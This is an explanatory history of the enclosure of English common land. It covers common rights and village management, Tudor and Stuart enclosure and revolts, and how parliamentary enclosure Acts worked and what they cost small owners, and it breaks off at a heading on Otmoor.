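# English enclosure of the commons and the loss of a subsistence fallback

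## What was common land, and what could people take from it?

Common land, or the commons, was land that several people had the right to use for set purposes although they did not own or rent it. In England, the people who used it, called commoners, mainly grazed animals there, but they also cut fuel, dug sand and clay, and gathered food. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, landowners turned most of this land into private property through enclosure, which ended common rights and divided the land into separate holdings, usually fenced. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) traces the argument over enclosure's effects back at least 250 years. Much of it concerns the poor, who may have lost part of their living when the commons were enclosed.

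The historian Shaw-Taylor, in *Who had access to common land?*, estimates that perhaps half of England and Wales was common land in 1500. Today about 3 percent of England is common, or 986,000 acres according to Winchester (2022) in *Commons in the British Landscape*. The estimate for 1500 is much less certain. Clark and Clark (2001), in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, treated land belonging to charities as a sample of the whole country and arrived at 27 percent in 1600 and, more tentatively, a third in 1500. Both estimates for 1500 include a great deal of privately owned ploughland that was common for only part of the year.

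### Fields, meadow and waste

The classic open-field village lay in a fertile belt running from Dorset and Hampshire up through the Midlands to the Yorkshire coast. Large, unfenced arable fields, usually three, surrounded the houses, and each owner held scattered strips in them. Slater (1907), in *The English Peasantry and the Enclosure of Common Fields*, visited and mapped Laxton in Nottinghamshire, where a single ploughed ridge was five and a half yards wide and normally a furlong (220 yards) long, or about a quarter of an acre. A holding of twenty acres might consist of thirty separate pieces. The scattering gave every farmer some land in each field, and so a share of each crop every year. It was also a nuisance for farmers such as one in Northamptonshire who held 175 acres in 192 parcels in the 1890s.

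The strips were private property while a crop stood on them. The owner or tenant sowed and reaped them and kept the grain. After the harvest, everyone with grazing rights could turn animals on to the stubble of the whole field, whoever owned the ground.

Common meadow worked in much the same way. It was grassland, usually by a stream and liable to flood, where people marked out plots with pegs or stones. Each villager cut hay from their own plots, and then the meadow became shared pasture.

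The waste was permanent rough grazing such as heath, fen or moor, and despite its name, people used it heavily. In law, the soil, minerals, gravel and sporting rights belonged to the lord of the manor, the landlord who held the local estate and its court. *The Village Labourer, 1760–1832* (Hammond and Hammond, 1912), a history strongly sympathetic to the rural poor, describes how lawyers explained everyone else's rights over the waste as concessions that some lord had made in the distant past. These rights still bound the lord. Under a statute of 1235, he could fence off part of the waste only if he left enough for his tenants.

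### The year at Laxton

Laxton still has open fields, and the University of Nottingham's *Grazing, pasture and common land* gives the dates when animals there were moved. The three fields followed a fixed rotation: wheat in the first year, spring-sown crops such as barley, oats, peas or beans in the second, and fallow in the third, when the field was left without a crop to recover.

In early summer, two fields were under crops and closed to loose animals. Sheep grazed the fallow field, and other animals were tethered on the sykes, unploughed grassy strips within the arable fields. Some cottagers also grazed sheep on the waste. The meadows were growing hay. Villagers aimed to finish haymaking by Lammas, 1 August, and then "broke" the meadows, or opened them to animals, until 1 November. After that the ground was too wet to bear them.

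The church bell rang when the grain harvest was in, and villagers with strips drove their animals on to the wheat stubble. The animals grazed there until 15 October, when ploughing for the spring crops had to begin, and then on the stubble of the spring-sown field until 23 November. Cows and horses then went into barns for the winter. The sheep stayed, because that field was about to lie fallow, and they manured it until the following October, in time for the next wheat. Grazing on the waste ended on 8 October, after which cottagers had to keep their stock on the small plots beside their houses.

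The dates differed in other villages. At Castor in Northamptonshire, the meadows were open from 12 August to 14 February. At the Hampshire manor of Romsey Extra, tenants could not put sheep on the common field until fifteen days after the harvest, or in the meadow until 1 November, according to *Co-operation and conflict*, Healey's study of how villages managed their commons before enclosure.

Opening day mattered because a slow neighbour delayed everyone's grazing, and anyone who turned in cattle too early could ruin a standing crop. In Eakring, next to Laxton, the rule was that if only one man still had hay on the meadow, the others could turn in their cattle to eat it. His hay was safe if he persuaded just one neighbour to leave a haycock there too.

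### What people took

Grazing was the most valuable use of the commons and the one villages guarded most closely. Fuel probably came next for a poor household. In the northern hills tenants cut peat and turf to burn, a right that lawyers called turbary. Elsewhere people burned furze (gorse) or bracken. In wooded manors tenants often had old rights to take wood for particular purposes: firebote for burning, housebote for repairing the house, hedgebote for hedges and ploughbote for ploughs.

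People also dug stone, clay and sand for building, though their claims to these could conflict with the lord's ownership of the soil. In 1603 the tenants of Merdon in Hampshire claimed a custom of digging earth, sand, clay and chalk anywhere in the commons. The fens, the large marshes of eastern England and a few other low-lying districts, supplied fish and reeds as well as pasture.

Gleaning meant collecting the grain that harvesters had left behind on the arable fields. Some villages reserved gleaning for the poor. As Healey notes, they also limited how much one person could glean, kept out people from other parishes and sometimes turned away those who did not seem poor enough. By the eighteenth century there were attempts to end the practice.

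### Who had a right, and who was only tolerated

A common right was a legally recognised right to use common land, and there were two main ways to hold one. The first was to own or rent strips of land in the open fields, which entitled a farmer to graze animals on the waste and on everyone's stubble. The second was to own or rent a common-right cottage, a dwelling that carried common rights. At Laxton, where such a house was called a "toft", everyone knew which cottages had common rights. A house rebuilt on the same spot kept the right, but a new house elsewhere had none.

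A labourer could live in a cottage that carried common rights and still have no grazing. Slater found that a Laxton farmer who owned or rented several tofts could sublet them to labourers and keep the grazing for himself. A complaint about this old practice appears in a poem of 1548, in which landlords let a poor man a rotten house but keep the common that used to go with it.

Many people had only customary use of the commons, which others tolerated by habit but which the users could not prove as a legal right. The line between customary use and legal right was blurred, because courts would accept long use as evidence of an ancient grant if it was attached to a particular house or holding, but not if a village at large claimed it. In Gateward's case, early in the seventeenth century, the judges held that "inhabitants" were too vague a body to own a right, so the people of Stixwould in Lincolnshire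 lost their custom of turning out cattle on the waste.

Even a good claim might depend on memory. The University of Nottingham's *Transcripts for Theme 2* include papers from a late seventeenth-century dispute over whether one of Laxton's commons lay in Laxton manor or the neighbouring one. Witnesses recalled walking the boundary in their youth with old men who said they had done the same as boys. In another dispute, in 1680, a Laxton tenant feared that his neighbours would have no remedy "when our Evidence are Dead". The difference between a right and a habit mattered more at enclosure, when owners of common rights received land in exchange for them.

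Contrary to popular belief, common land was not open to everyone. Every common excluded some people. Some of them came from neighbouring villages, but others lived locally. In 1670 the court at Bausley, on the Welsh border, forbade any inhabitant without a right of common to put out a beast, horse or sheep. Millom in Cumberland had barred lodgers and squatters from grazing more than a century before. Still, Healey thinks most people in places that still had commons had some form of access, though the lucrative grazing may have been quite restricted. A family might have no right to keep a cow on the common but still burn turf from it.

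### Stints and the manor court

Each commoner gains from adding another animal to a shared pasture, while all of them bear the damage from overgrazing. English villages dealt with this in two ways. The older rule, levancy and couchancy, let commoners graze only as many animals as they could feed through the winter from their own holdings. The rule favoured bigger farmers, who had more hay, and was hard to enforce, although Laxton's court fined one man five shillings in 1667 for having more sheep on the common in summer than he had kept in winter.

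The other method was the stint, a fixed number of animals for each holder of common rights. Winchester and Straughton (2010), in *Stints and sustainability*, count it among the main ways of controlling livestock on English commons. In the more intensively farmed south, it gradually replaced the winter-feed rule. A survey of 29 southern manors in 1591 found 21 that relied on stints alone. It recorded five with no limit, all forest manors, where commons tended to be larger.

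The usual stint for a common-right cottage was two cows and perhaps six to ten sheep, according to Shaw-Taylor. Holders of open-field land had stints proportional to their acreage, such as one cow for every thirty acres. At that rate, a cottage carried the right to graze as many cows as sixty acres of open-field land did, which helps to explain why some wealthy farmers bought cottages for the grazing.

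The manor court set these numbers. It met under the lord's authority, but a jury of local tenants made most of the decisions about which crop went in which field, when each field opened and how many animals each holder could put out. The court appointed officers to enforce the rules, and offenders paid fines. Castlerigg and Derwentwater in Cumberland had about 22 officers in 1590, including two "swyne lokers" to watch the pigs. In 1751 the Laxton jury fined Francis Nelson 13 shillings and 4 pence for trespasses that included letting his horses into the corn, and fined two of the village's officers a shilling for neglecting their duties.

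A stint protected the pasture only if it applied to everyone. The Laxton tenant who worried about dead witnesses was protesting against an agreement that let a man from the neighbouring hamlet graze as many animals as he liked in Laxton's best field, while Laxton's own people would still have been limited to their stints.

### The people of the village

Historians usually sort villagers into a few groups, though one household could fall into two of them.

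| Group | How they lived | Usual claim on the commons |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Rents from land and houses; the lord of the manor was one | The lord owned the soil of the waste; any landlord with strips or common-right cottages had rights through them |
| Tenant farmer | Farming rented land, often with hired labour | A stint in proportion to acreage, sometimes cottage rights as well |
| Smallholder | Farming a few acres, owned or rented, sometimes with paid work besides | A small stint |
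| Cottager | A cottage, perhaps a strip or two, and wages | The cottage stint, if the dwelling carried one |
| Squatter | A hut and a cleared patch on the waste or in the woods, often with day labour | Customary use, which could harden into a right with time |
| Labourer | Mainly farm wages | Depended on the dwelling; some had a right and others had none |

The mix varied a good deal from place to place. Stanwell in Middlesex, which Hammond and Hammond offer as a fair example of an eighteenth-century village, had four large proprietors at its enclosure, 24 moderate ones, 24 small ones and 66 cottagers with common rights. They stress that people could move between these groups. For example, a young farm servant living in the employer's house might save enough to marry and rent a cottage with common rights, then add strips of land one at a time. They doubt that many labourers had neither land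 nor rights, though later historians have disputed this.

### Fallback and wage dependence

A fallback is what a person can live on if they refuse, or cannot get, paid work or trade. For a cottager it might be a cow on the common, a pig, a stack of turf and a sack of gleaned corn. In 1797 small owners and other holders of common rights at Raunds in Northamptonshire petitioned Parliament against the enclosure of their parish. They said their cows kept their families in the depth of winter, when farmers would not sell them the smallest portion of milk "even for their Money". The petitioners were defending their own property, but a household with a cow did have milk whether or not anyone would sell it any.

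A household is wage-dependent if it cannot support itself without selling its labour. An introduction to Slater's book describes the villager after enclosure as "entirely dependent on a weekly wage". Most cottagers already depended partly on wages before enclosure, because two cows and a few sheep would rarely have fed a family all year. But with a cow they could go longer without wages, or turn down the worst offers. A labourer with no strips, no animals and no common-right cottage had little of that protection even while the commons were open.

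## How was land enclosed before Parliament took over, and who resisted?

Many English villages lost their commons long before 1750, when Acts of Parliament became the usual way to enclose land. Gonner (1912), in *Common Land and Inclosure*, argued that enclosure went on continuously between the two bursts, in the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, in which historians had placed most of it. Some landlords got rid of their tenants and put sheep on the fields. Elsewhere neighbours swapped strips and fenced them off a few acres at a time, or all the owners signed an agreement to divide the land.

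### Eviction, exchange and agreement

Littlecote in Buckinghamshire is one of the villages that disappeared. Its landowner, Thomas Pigott, began enclosing land for sheep in the late fifteenth century. By 1507 he had finished, and the village was empty.

To clear a village lawfully, a landlord had to get all the land into his own hands. Many of his tenants were copyholders, who held land by the custom of the manor and kept a copy of the entry in the manor court's roll as proof. Some could leave the land to their children. Others held it only until the people named in the copy, often three, had died. The landlord could then refuse to renew or ask for an entry fee that the family could not pay. He could also buy out the freeholders, who owned their land. Once he had everything, the common rights ended because nobody else was left to hold them. Lawyers called this unity of possession. The courts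 made it harder to achieve by requiring the legal interests he combined to be identical, according to *From Unanimity to Proportionality* (2013), a legal history of enclosure. Once the common rights had ended, he could hedge the fields, let the ploughland go to grass and hire a shepherd.

The University of Oxford's *Enclosing the English Commons* describes how the landlord at Stuntney, near Cambridge, bought up so much land that the remaining villagers found it prohibitively difficult to farm.

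Piecemeal enclosure was quieter. A farmer bought or exchanged strips until he had several side by side, then hedged them and kept the village's animals off his stubble. Each time, his neighbours lost a few acres of grazing. Custom allowed this on some manors. Elsewhere, lawyers disagreed about whether open fields were common by nature or only because the owners kept agreeing to share them, and the courts never settled the question. The process could also stop halfway. A map of about 1640 shows a row of small hedged fields along the boundary between Apethorpe and King's Cliffe in Northamptonshire, on the far edge of the open fields. The enclosed area outside the two villages had not grown by the time the rest of the land was enclosed, in 1777 and 1809.

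Heldring and colleagues explain that enclosing a whole parish at once required every landowner's consent, so it was easier where there were few landowners. People who used the commons only by custom had no say. At Wombleton in Yorkshire, the parties signed an agreement to enclose the town pasture on 17 November 1753. They appointed commissioners, who drew up a legally binding list of the new plots and their owners by the following June. The North Yorkshire County Record Office's *Enclosure by agreement* reports that most of the surrounding district, the North Riding, was enclosed by private agreement until about then.

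If an owner signed an enclosure agreement and then changed his mind, the common-law courts could only make him pay damages, but the Court of Chancery could order him to carry it out. *The Inclosure of Common Fields in the Seventeenth Century* (Leonard, 1905) gave Chancery a key role in the enclosures of that century. Some owners went there before any dispute arose, as at Marston, near Oxford, where they staged a friendly lawsuit to obtain a decree. The court could also be flexible about consent. In 1687 it ruled that a husband's agreement did not bind his widow, but it still refused to let her challenge the enclosure, because the enclosure had made her land more valuable.

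Even so, a single determined owner could stop an enclosure. This helps explain why enclosers later turned to Parliament, where the consent of those who owned a large majority of the land by value was enough.

### How much had gone by 1750?

The best-known chronology is by the historian J. R. Wordie, who published these estimates in 1983.

| Period | Share of England enclosed |
|---|---|
| Before 1500 | 45% |
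| 1500–1599 | 2% |
| 1600–1699 | 24% |
| 1700–1799 | 13% |
| 1800–1914 | 11% |
| Still common in 1914 | 5% |

On these figures, very little land was enclosed in the century of More and Kett, and about as much was enclosed in the following century as in the whole period of parliamentary enclosure. The 45 percent includes places, such as parts of Kent and Essex, where farmers had never had open fields, so it does not mean that villagers had lost common rights over almost half the country.

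Acts of Parliament left good records, but private agreements often left none, so estimates of enclosure in the earlier centuries depend heavily on how much land is assumed to have been enclosed at the start. Clark and Clark think Wordie underestimated how much was already enclosed in 1500, and so overestimated how much was enclosed afterwards. Wordie's table leaves 55 percent of England common in 1500 and 53 percent in 1600, while Clark and Clark estimate a third and 27 percent. If they are right, there was little common land in 1600 beyond what Parliament later enclosed, and most of the enclosure attributed to the seventeenth century did not happen then. Their sample of charity land may itself be biased, because donors would have preferred land that brought in rent, and a share in a moor brought in very little.

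The historian John Chapman based his objection on later enclosure. He estimated that landowners enclosed more than seven million acres by Act in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and perhaps another 1.8 million by formal agreement without an Act. *From Unanimity to Proportionality* adds the commons that survived and the land that owners had enclosed informally, bit by bit, and concludes that nearly a third of England was still open in 1700. Wordie's table gives 29 percent. The two sides are much closer on 1700 than on 1500 or 1600.

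National totals also hide local differences, such as the substantial enclosure in Northamptonshire during the sixteenth century. Owners there completely enclosed 43 of about 400 townships (the farming units into which parishes were often divided) in that century and 57 in the seventeenth. By 1727, about 43 percent of the county was already enclosed.

Most of the argument about the poor concerns the years after 1750, by which time perhaps two-thirds of England had no common rights left. If an Act of Parliament in 1790 did little harm to a parish's labourers, this may be because they had no common rights left to lose. Earlier enclosure could still have harmed their great-grandparents. Heldring and colleagues compare parishes enclosed by Act with parishes that were not, but many of the latter had already lost their commons by other means. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of an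 Act, which may differ from the effect of enclosure.

### The Crown against depopulation

John Rous, a Warwickshire priest, made the first recorded written complaint about enclosure between 1459 and 1486, according to the magazine The Land (2009). In 1489 Parliament passed a statute against "pulling down of towns" (meaning villages). Anyone who owned a house let with at least twenty acres of ploughland had to keep the house standing and the land under the plough. If he did not, his own lord could take half the property's profits until the owner complied.

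The Crown wanted taxpayers, soldiers and grain, and it feared vagrants, but it did not set out to protect common rights. A cottager with two cows on the waste and no land of his own fell below the twenty-acre threshold, so the statute gave him nothing if he lost his grazing.

Thomas More gave the most famous account of eviction in *Utopia*, published in 1516. A traveller in the book, Raphael Hythloday, complains that English sheep "eate up and swallow down the very men them selfes", in the wording of an early translation. He describes landlords driving out tenants by fraud or force. The families sell their belongings for very little, and when the money is gone they can only beg or steal. They cannot find farm work because one shepherd can now watch land that once needed many workers. In this account, the tenants lost their own living and the demand for their labour at the same time. Hythloday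 is a fictional character arguing a case, so his account does not show how often this happened, but More evidently expected his readers to recognise the complaint.

In 1517 Cardinal Wolsey, Henry VIII's chief minister, sent commissioners across most of England to investigate enclosure. Local juries told them on oath which houses had fallen into ruin since 1488, and who had turned ploughland into pasture or parks. The government then pursued offenders in the courts. The Exchequer's rolls contain 607 entries about such cases, but the same case often appears two or three times before it was dismissed, and the entries stop in 1599.

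Parliament kept passing tillage acts until 1597. An act of 1534 generally limited an owner to 2,400 sheep, and in 1549 the government tried taxing sheep by the head. Enforcement was weak, partly because the local gentry who sat as magistrates were often enclosers themselves. In 1578 the Spencers of Althorp had more than 14,000 sheep in Warwickshire and another 3,691 in Northamptonshire. Parliament repealed most of the tillage laws in 1624. Charles I still fined enclosers in the 1630s, but the historian W. E. Tate, quoted in Gosling's *Halting and reversing enclosure in the 1630s*, suspected that "baser motives" mattered more by then. The fines raised money while the king ruled without Parliament, and an encloser who paid could usually keep his hedges.

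### Kett's Rebellion, 1549

In July 1549 a crowd at Wymondham in Norfolk began pulling down landowners' fences. One of those landowners, a lawyer named John Flowerdew, paid them to pull down his rival Robert Kett's fences instead. Kett, a prosperous tanner, agreed that the fences were wrong, helped to take them down and became the crowd's leader.

They marched to Norwich and camped on Mousehold Heath outside the city, where their numbers grew to perhaps 16,000. They sent the government 29 demands. They wanted rents and the price of meadow land returned to their 1485 levels, rivers open to everyone for fishing, and freedom for the remaining bondmen, or serfs. They asked for an end to new enclosure in only one demand, and made an exception for land already enclosed to grow saffron. In another, they asked that "no lord of no mannor shall comon uppon the Comons".

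This last demand points to a different grievance from More's. Norfolk lords kept large flocks, which were crowding other people's animals off the pasture. A commoner could so lose most of the value of a common while it was still open and he still had a legal right to use it.

The rebels refused a pardon, took Norwich and drove out a first royal army. The Earl of Warwick then led a larger army, including German mercenaries, and defeated the rebels at Dussindale on 27 August. Perhaps 3,000 rebels died. The authorities hanged Kett from the walls of Norwich Castle in December. By then the Duke of Somerset, who governed for the young Edward VI and had sent out commissioners against enclosure the year before, had fallen from power. Parliament then dropped the sheep tax and confirmed the lords' old power to fence off spare waste.

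### The Midland Rising, 1607

The next large revolt was more plainly about enclosure. From the eve of May Day 1607, crowds in Northamptonshire, Warwickshire and Leicestershire dug up hedges and filled in ditches, and people began to call them "levellers" and "diggers". Several thousand gathered at Hillmorton and at Cotesbach. Their leader was a tinker, John Reynolds, known as Captain Pouch, who claimed authority from the King and from God to destroy enclosures. He told his followers that the contents of his pouch would protect them, but his captors found a piece of green cheese in it.

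The protesters asked for less than Kett had. They wanted recently enclosed fields reopened, and they complained that landlords had emptied villages to make room for sheep. One place they attacked was Haselbech, which Sir Thomas Tresham had enclosed in 1598 to increase his rents. He badly needed the money because he paid heavy fines for being a Catholic, but the scheme failed and he had to sell at a loss.

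The rising ended on 8 June at Newton, on the land of another branch of the Treshams. The local militia was reluctant to fight, so the gentry armed their own servants, who charged the crowd and killed forty or fifty people. The authorities executed the leaders, including Reynolds. But that summer James I sent commissioners into seven Midland counties to investigate depopulation, and the government prosecuted some of the enclosers they named.

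### Were there mass evictions?

Marx argued that the evictions helped create the workforce that industry later hired. The classic scholarly account of the evictions is Tawney's *The Agrarian Problem in the Sixteenth Century* (1912). Tawney argued that rising prices gave landlords a strong reason to replace tenants on old fixed rents, and that many copyholders could do little to resist because their tenancies expired or their entry fees had no fixed limit.

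A few years earlier, Edwin Gay had added up the acreage the royal commissions reported. His total for 1455 to 1607 was about half a million acres, a little under 3 percent of the 24 counties he covered. If that is roughly right, most English villagers never saw an eviction of the kind More described. Tawney replied that Gay had divided by the whole area of each county, including moors, when the losses fell on farmland. The losses were also mainly in the Midlands.

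It is hard to say whether Gay's figure is too high or too low. Bradley (1918) pointed out in *The Enclosures in England* that the returns have serious gaps, so anyone using them has to estimate a good deal. Juries may have been afraid to name a powerful neighbour. But the historian Eric Kerridge noted that the returns record accusations, and some of the accused later cleared themselves in court.

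Bradley's larger objection was to the usual story that landlords evicted people because wool had become so profitable. She found that wool prices fell in the fifteenth century and rose more slowly than wheat prices in the sixteenth. She argued that centuries of cropping had worn out the open fields. Tenants were already abandoning land before the Black Death of 1348, and in the thirteenth century the lord of the Berkeley estates could not find tenants at the old rents. Landlords turned such land over to grass because it no longer grew enough corn. After some years of rest it often recovered, and farmers ploughed it again.

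Her price evidence counts against the wool story, but it does not prove that the soil had failed. The University of Toronto lecture notes *The Enclosure Movements in Tudor-Stuart England, ca. 1520* (2012) offer a simpler reason for the early conversions to pasture. The population had fallen, wages were high, and sheep needed far fewer workers than corn, so a landlord could gain by converting even if the price of wool had not risen. The notes also attribute part of the demand for pasture to a boom in cloth exports to Antwerp from the 1460s to the 1520s.

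Either explanation makes some of the early cases look less brutal, since a landlord did not have to evict anyone from a farm that stood empty. A tenant who lost his land in 1460 could also look for another vacant holding, or for work at good wages. A family evicted in 1600 faced many more rivals for land and work, because the population was growing, from about 2.3 million in the 1520s to 5.6 million around 1650.

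In 1969 Kerridge argued that Tawney had misread the law. He showed that courts would enforce a manor's custom against its lord, so a copyholder with a right of inheritance was nearly as safe as a freeholder. Secure tenure did sometimes obstruct landlords. At Glapthorn in Northamptonshire, Thomas Brudenell wanted to enclose, but freeholders and tenants with leases for life stood in his way, so he settled for rearranging his own land and doubling the rents.

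That case also shows the limits of Kerridge's defence, because the tenants kept their farms but paid twice as much for them. A lease for life ended at death, and the law did nothing for people who had no tenancy worth defending. The University of Toronto notes estimate that cottagers made up perhaps 30 percent of the Midland peasantry and call them the first and major victims, especially when landlords enclosed the village commons.

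Kerridge's and Gay's work together makes a nationwide clearance of the peasantry in the sixteenth century very unlikely. The Northamptonshire evidence fits this, since 32 of the 43 townships that owners enclosed completely in that century were hamlets or other small settlements. But the commissioners were counting ruined farmhouses and lost ploughland, so their returns would not have included a cottager who stayed in his cottage but had to sell his cow because the common had become somebody's sheep pasture.

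## How did an Act of Parliament end common rights?

Each enclosure Act ended the common rights over a named parish or common and empowered commissioners to divide the land among its owners, even if some objected. Parliament passed the first in 1604, for Radipole in Dorset, but such Acts were rare until the mid-eighteenth century. One possible reason they then became the main method of enclosure is that a single objector could block a private agreement. Turner (1986), in *Parliamentary Enclosures*, suggests another reason, that rights had become so subdivided that owners needed a referee.

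### Petition and consent

An enclosure usually began with a few large landowners. Arthur Young, a farming writer who supported enclosure, reported in 1771 that they generally settled the main points and chose their attorney before they called a meeting of the other owners. They then petitioned Parliament, and a single signature was enough. Until 1774 the petitioner did not have to tell the neighbours. Lord Carbery's 1772 petition to enclose 1,200 acres went through all its stages in the House of Commons in nineteen days. From 1774 the Commons required a notice on the church door on three Sundays in August or September, because people had often not learned that their land was to be enclosed until the process was nearly over.

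The petitioners' lawyer drafted a bill. A list of the parish's landowners accompanied it, giving the value of each holding and whether its owner consented, objected or was neutral. Until 1836, no law set how much consent was needed. Parliament usually expected consent from the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the property by value, so one large owner could outweigh everyone else in the village.

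Hammond and Hammond give an invented example in *The Village Labourer*. A squire owns 800 acres of enclosed land. The rest of the parish is 200 acres of open field, where a hundred villagers have strips, and 1,000 acres of common. The common is not counted, so the squire owns 800 of the 1,000 acres counted, or four-fifths, and can force the enclosure of fields and a common in which he owns nothing.

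They admit that this is an extreme case, but there were real ones like it. At Wraisbury in Buckinghamshire, in 1799, opponents claimed to speak for the great majority of owners. The committee that examined the bill valued the objectors' property at £6 18s. out of £295 14s., just over 2 percent. Parliament also did not always hold to the threshold. In 1801 the owners of 72 percent of the land at Histon and Impington, near Cambridge, had agreed to enclosure. The Commons sent the bill back, and the committee recounted by land-tax assessment. The share fell to 62 percent, which the Commons accepted.

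The list contained only owners, so it excluded people without a provable title before Parliament had seen the bill. A labourer who rented a common-right cottage was not on it, though his landlord was. It also left out squatters and anyone else who used the common by custom.

### The committee

The House of Commons sent each enclosure bill to a committee made up of the member in charge of the bill, others he chose, and the members for the affected county and its neighbours. In 1825 a Commons inquiry found that the committee members were generally the men with the greatest interest in the result.

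The letters of George Selwyn, who chaired the committee on the bill to enclose King's Sedgmoor in Somerset in 1775, are a rare inside account of an enclosure bill. Thirty-five villages and hamlets claimed grazing on the moor's 18,000 acres. Selwyn wrote to a friend that the enclosure would free Lord Bolingbroke "from all his difficulties", meaning his gambling debts. Opponents had collected 749 signatures and said that only 213 people had signed in favour, but Selwyn still recommended the bill. The Commons rejected it by 59 votes to 35 because it was not the bill that the promoters had shown to people in Somerset.

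A partial committee did not guarantee that an enclosure bill would pass. Between 1760 and 1800, 566 bills failed and 1,916 became Acts, a failure rate much the same as for other legislation. According to Tate's research, bills often failed because their promoters had not followed the Commons' rules in detail. Those rules covered matters such as notices, named commissioners and compensation for the lord of the manor, but not what would happen to people who used the common without owning anything.

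### Commissioners, claims and award

The Act named the commissioners, usually three, and a surveyor. Sir John Sinclair, who ran the semi-official Board of Agriculture, had 1,800 Acts examined in the 1790s and found that the lord of the manor normally chose one commissioner, the tithe-owner another, and the owners of most of the remaining property the third. Tithe was a tenth of farm produce, originally owed to the Church, though by then private owners often held the right to it. Until 1801 the lord could appoint his own bailiff as his commissioner.

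The surveyor mapped the land, and the commissioners invited claims by a set date. The Croydon Act required claimants to write down what they claimed, the tenure of the property it belonged to, and enough further detail to describe it "with Precision". This was the second point at which customary users dropped out, because a cottager might know only that he and his father before him had always cut turf on the heath.

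Heldring and colleagues stress that commissioners spent a long time interviewing residents to establish who used the commons and for what. But people with sound claims could still lose them on a technicality. In 1774, several claimants at Knaresborough in Yorkshire told Parliament that the commissioners had rejected their claims because of mistakes in the description of their property. When Sedgmoor was eventually enclosed, the commissioners allowed only 1,798 of 4,063 claims. That figure is hard to interpret because some of the rejected claims may have been invented.

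Some Acts let a disappointed claimant appeal to the county magistrates or bring a lawsuit, while others made the commissioners' decision final. The commissioners then drew the new map. The lord received a share for his ownership of the waste, the tithe-owner usually took land in place of the tithe, and the other owners received plots in exchange for their strips and common rights. If a cottage carried a common right, the land went to the cottage's owner, even if someone else had been using the right to graze a cow. The commissioners also laid out roads and ordered fences. Finally, they published the award, the legal document that listed every new plot, and had it read in public. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, this took just over three years, from June 1782 to August 1785.

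### Barton-upon-Humber

Maps reproduced by Heldring and colleagues show Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire before and after its enclosure in the 1790s. Before enclosure, the parish had three large open fields, a marsh, and shared pastures for cows and horses. Meadows ran down to the river at one end of the parish, and rough upland grazing, the common wolds, lay at the other. Almost the only hedged land was around the village.

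After the enclosure, there was no common land. Compact farms covered the parish, with new roads between them. Three families owned 63 percent of the parish: those of William Graburn, Marmaduke Nelson Graburn, and George and Sarah Uppleby. They were the landowners who had pushed for the enclosure.

These families already had large holdings in the old fields, so only some of the 63 percent was new land. The Upplebys owned the tithes and received land in exchange for giving them up. Other farmers could then keep their whole crop, but they had less ground to grow it on.

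Barton is unusually easy to follow because so little of it had been enclosed before. Elmstone Hardwicke in Gloucestershire was probably more typical. It still had no Act in 1838, but the owners of its three big farms had hedged much of their land in scattered pieces, with open fields in between.

### What it cost, and why people sold

The owners paid for the lawyers, the survey, the commissioners, the roads and the fences, mostly in proportion to their land. Heldring and colleagues cite Turner's 1984 estimate that this cost at least £12 an acre on average. At that rate, someone with 20 acres had to pay £240, almost five times the yearly income of such a farm in the late eighteenth century. Two years later, Turner wrote more cautiously that costs "could be as high as" £12 an acre with fencing included. Historians who thought the burden was light used an older estimate of £2 to £3 an acre.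 Even that is £40 to £60 for 20 acres, or roughly a year's income.

Fencing was hardest on the smallest owners because small plots have more boundary per acre. A square one-acre plot needs about 278 yards of fence, while a square 100-acre field needs about 2,783 yards, or 28 yards an acre. The small owner therefore had to put up ten times as much fence per acre, unless a neighbour shared the boundary. Many Acts also exempted the tithe-owner from fencing costs, which the other owners had to pay.

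Landholders had to pay for enclosure before they benefited from it. A large landowner could borrow against the estate and wait for rents to rise, but a smallholder might have to sell part of the land to pay for enclosing the rest. Someone who had held only a cottage right often received a plot no bigger than a garden. They still had to fence it, and it could not replace the use of a whole common.

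Many people who received plots of land in place of their common rights sold them at once. In Buckinghamshire, according to Turner, between 30 and 50 percent of landowners sold up within two or three years of enclosure, compared with a normal rate of below 20 percent in a decade. In Northamptonshire the smallest owners were the most likely to sell. People whose common rights had just become plots appeared in the tax records as owners for the first time, and many soon disappeared again. These new entries help explain why the historian J. D. Chambers found that the number of small owners rose at enclosure, which led him to conclude that it did them little harm.

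The sellers were paid, and some may have been glad of the money. The tax records show that they sold, but not whether they had a choice. Either way, the household had exchanged a yearly supply of grazing or fuel for a fixed sum of money.

### How many Acts, and when

Estimates of the number of enclosure Acts differ by a factor of two, mostly because historians have counted different things. Slater listed 2,565 Acts that enclosed open arable fields. Hammond and Hammond reprint a table based on his work that also includes Acts enclosing only waste. It counts 4,091 Acts, covering about six million acres, up to 1844. Heldring and colleagues count 5,383 Acts in all. Chapman's total of seven million acres also covers the rest of the nineteenth century. The totals for land differ less than those for Acts and come to about a fifth of England.

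Most parliamentary enclosure happened in two bursts of roughly twenty years each. The first was in the 1760s and 1770s, mainly on the heavy soils of the Midlands, where owners turned much of the ploughland into pasture. The second came during the wars with France between 1793 and 1815, when corn was expensive and it paid to plough lighter soils and heaths. Turner reckons that the Acts of these two periods enclosed 18 percent of England. Acts enclosed over half of Oxfordshire, Northamptonshire and Cambridgeshire in less than a century, but very little of the south-east or the Welsh borders.

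Besides the Acts for single places, Parliament passed several general ones.

| Year | What the general Act did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Let three-quarters of a village's farmers, by number and value, change the crop rotation and regulate stints, if the landowner and tithe-owner agreed |
| 1801 | Collected about forty standard clauses, which made each private Act cheaper to draft |
| 1836 | Let two-thirds of the owners, by number and value, enclose open arable fields without an Act of their own |
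| 1845 | Set up central Enclosure Commissioners, partly to prevent local injustice |

The Act of 1773 offered villages a way to improve their farming while keeping their open fields. Slater found a record of its use only at Hunmanby in Yorkshire, which obtained an ordinary enclosure Act in 1800. The Act of 1836 was the first of these Acts to require a majority of owners as well as of property, but by then the two great bursts of enclosure were over. Introducing the bill of 1845, Lord Lincoln told the Commons that its committees had neglected the rights of the poor in nineteen cases out of twenty, though he did not think they had done so wilfully. A poor man could not afford to come to London with a lawyer and witnesses, so the committees never heard about his claim.

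### Petitions, broken fences and Otmoor

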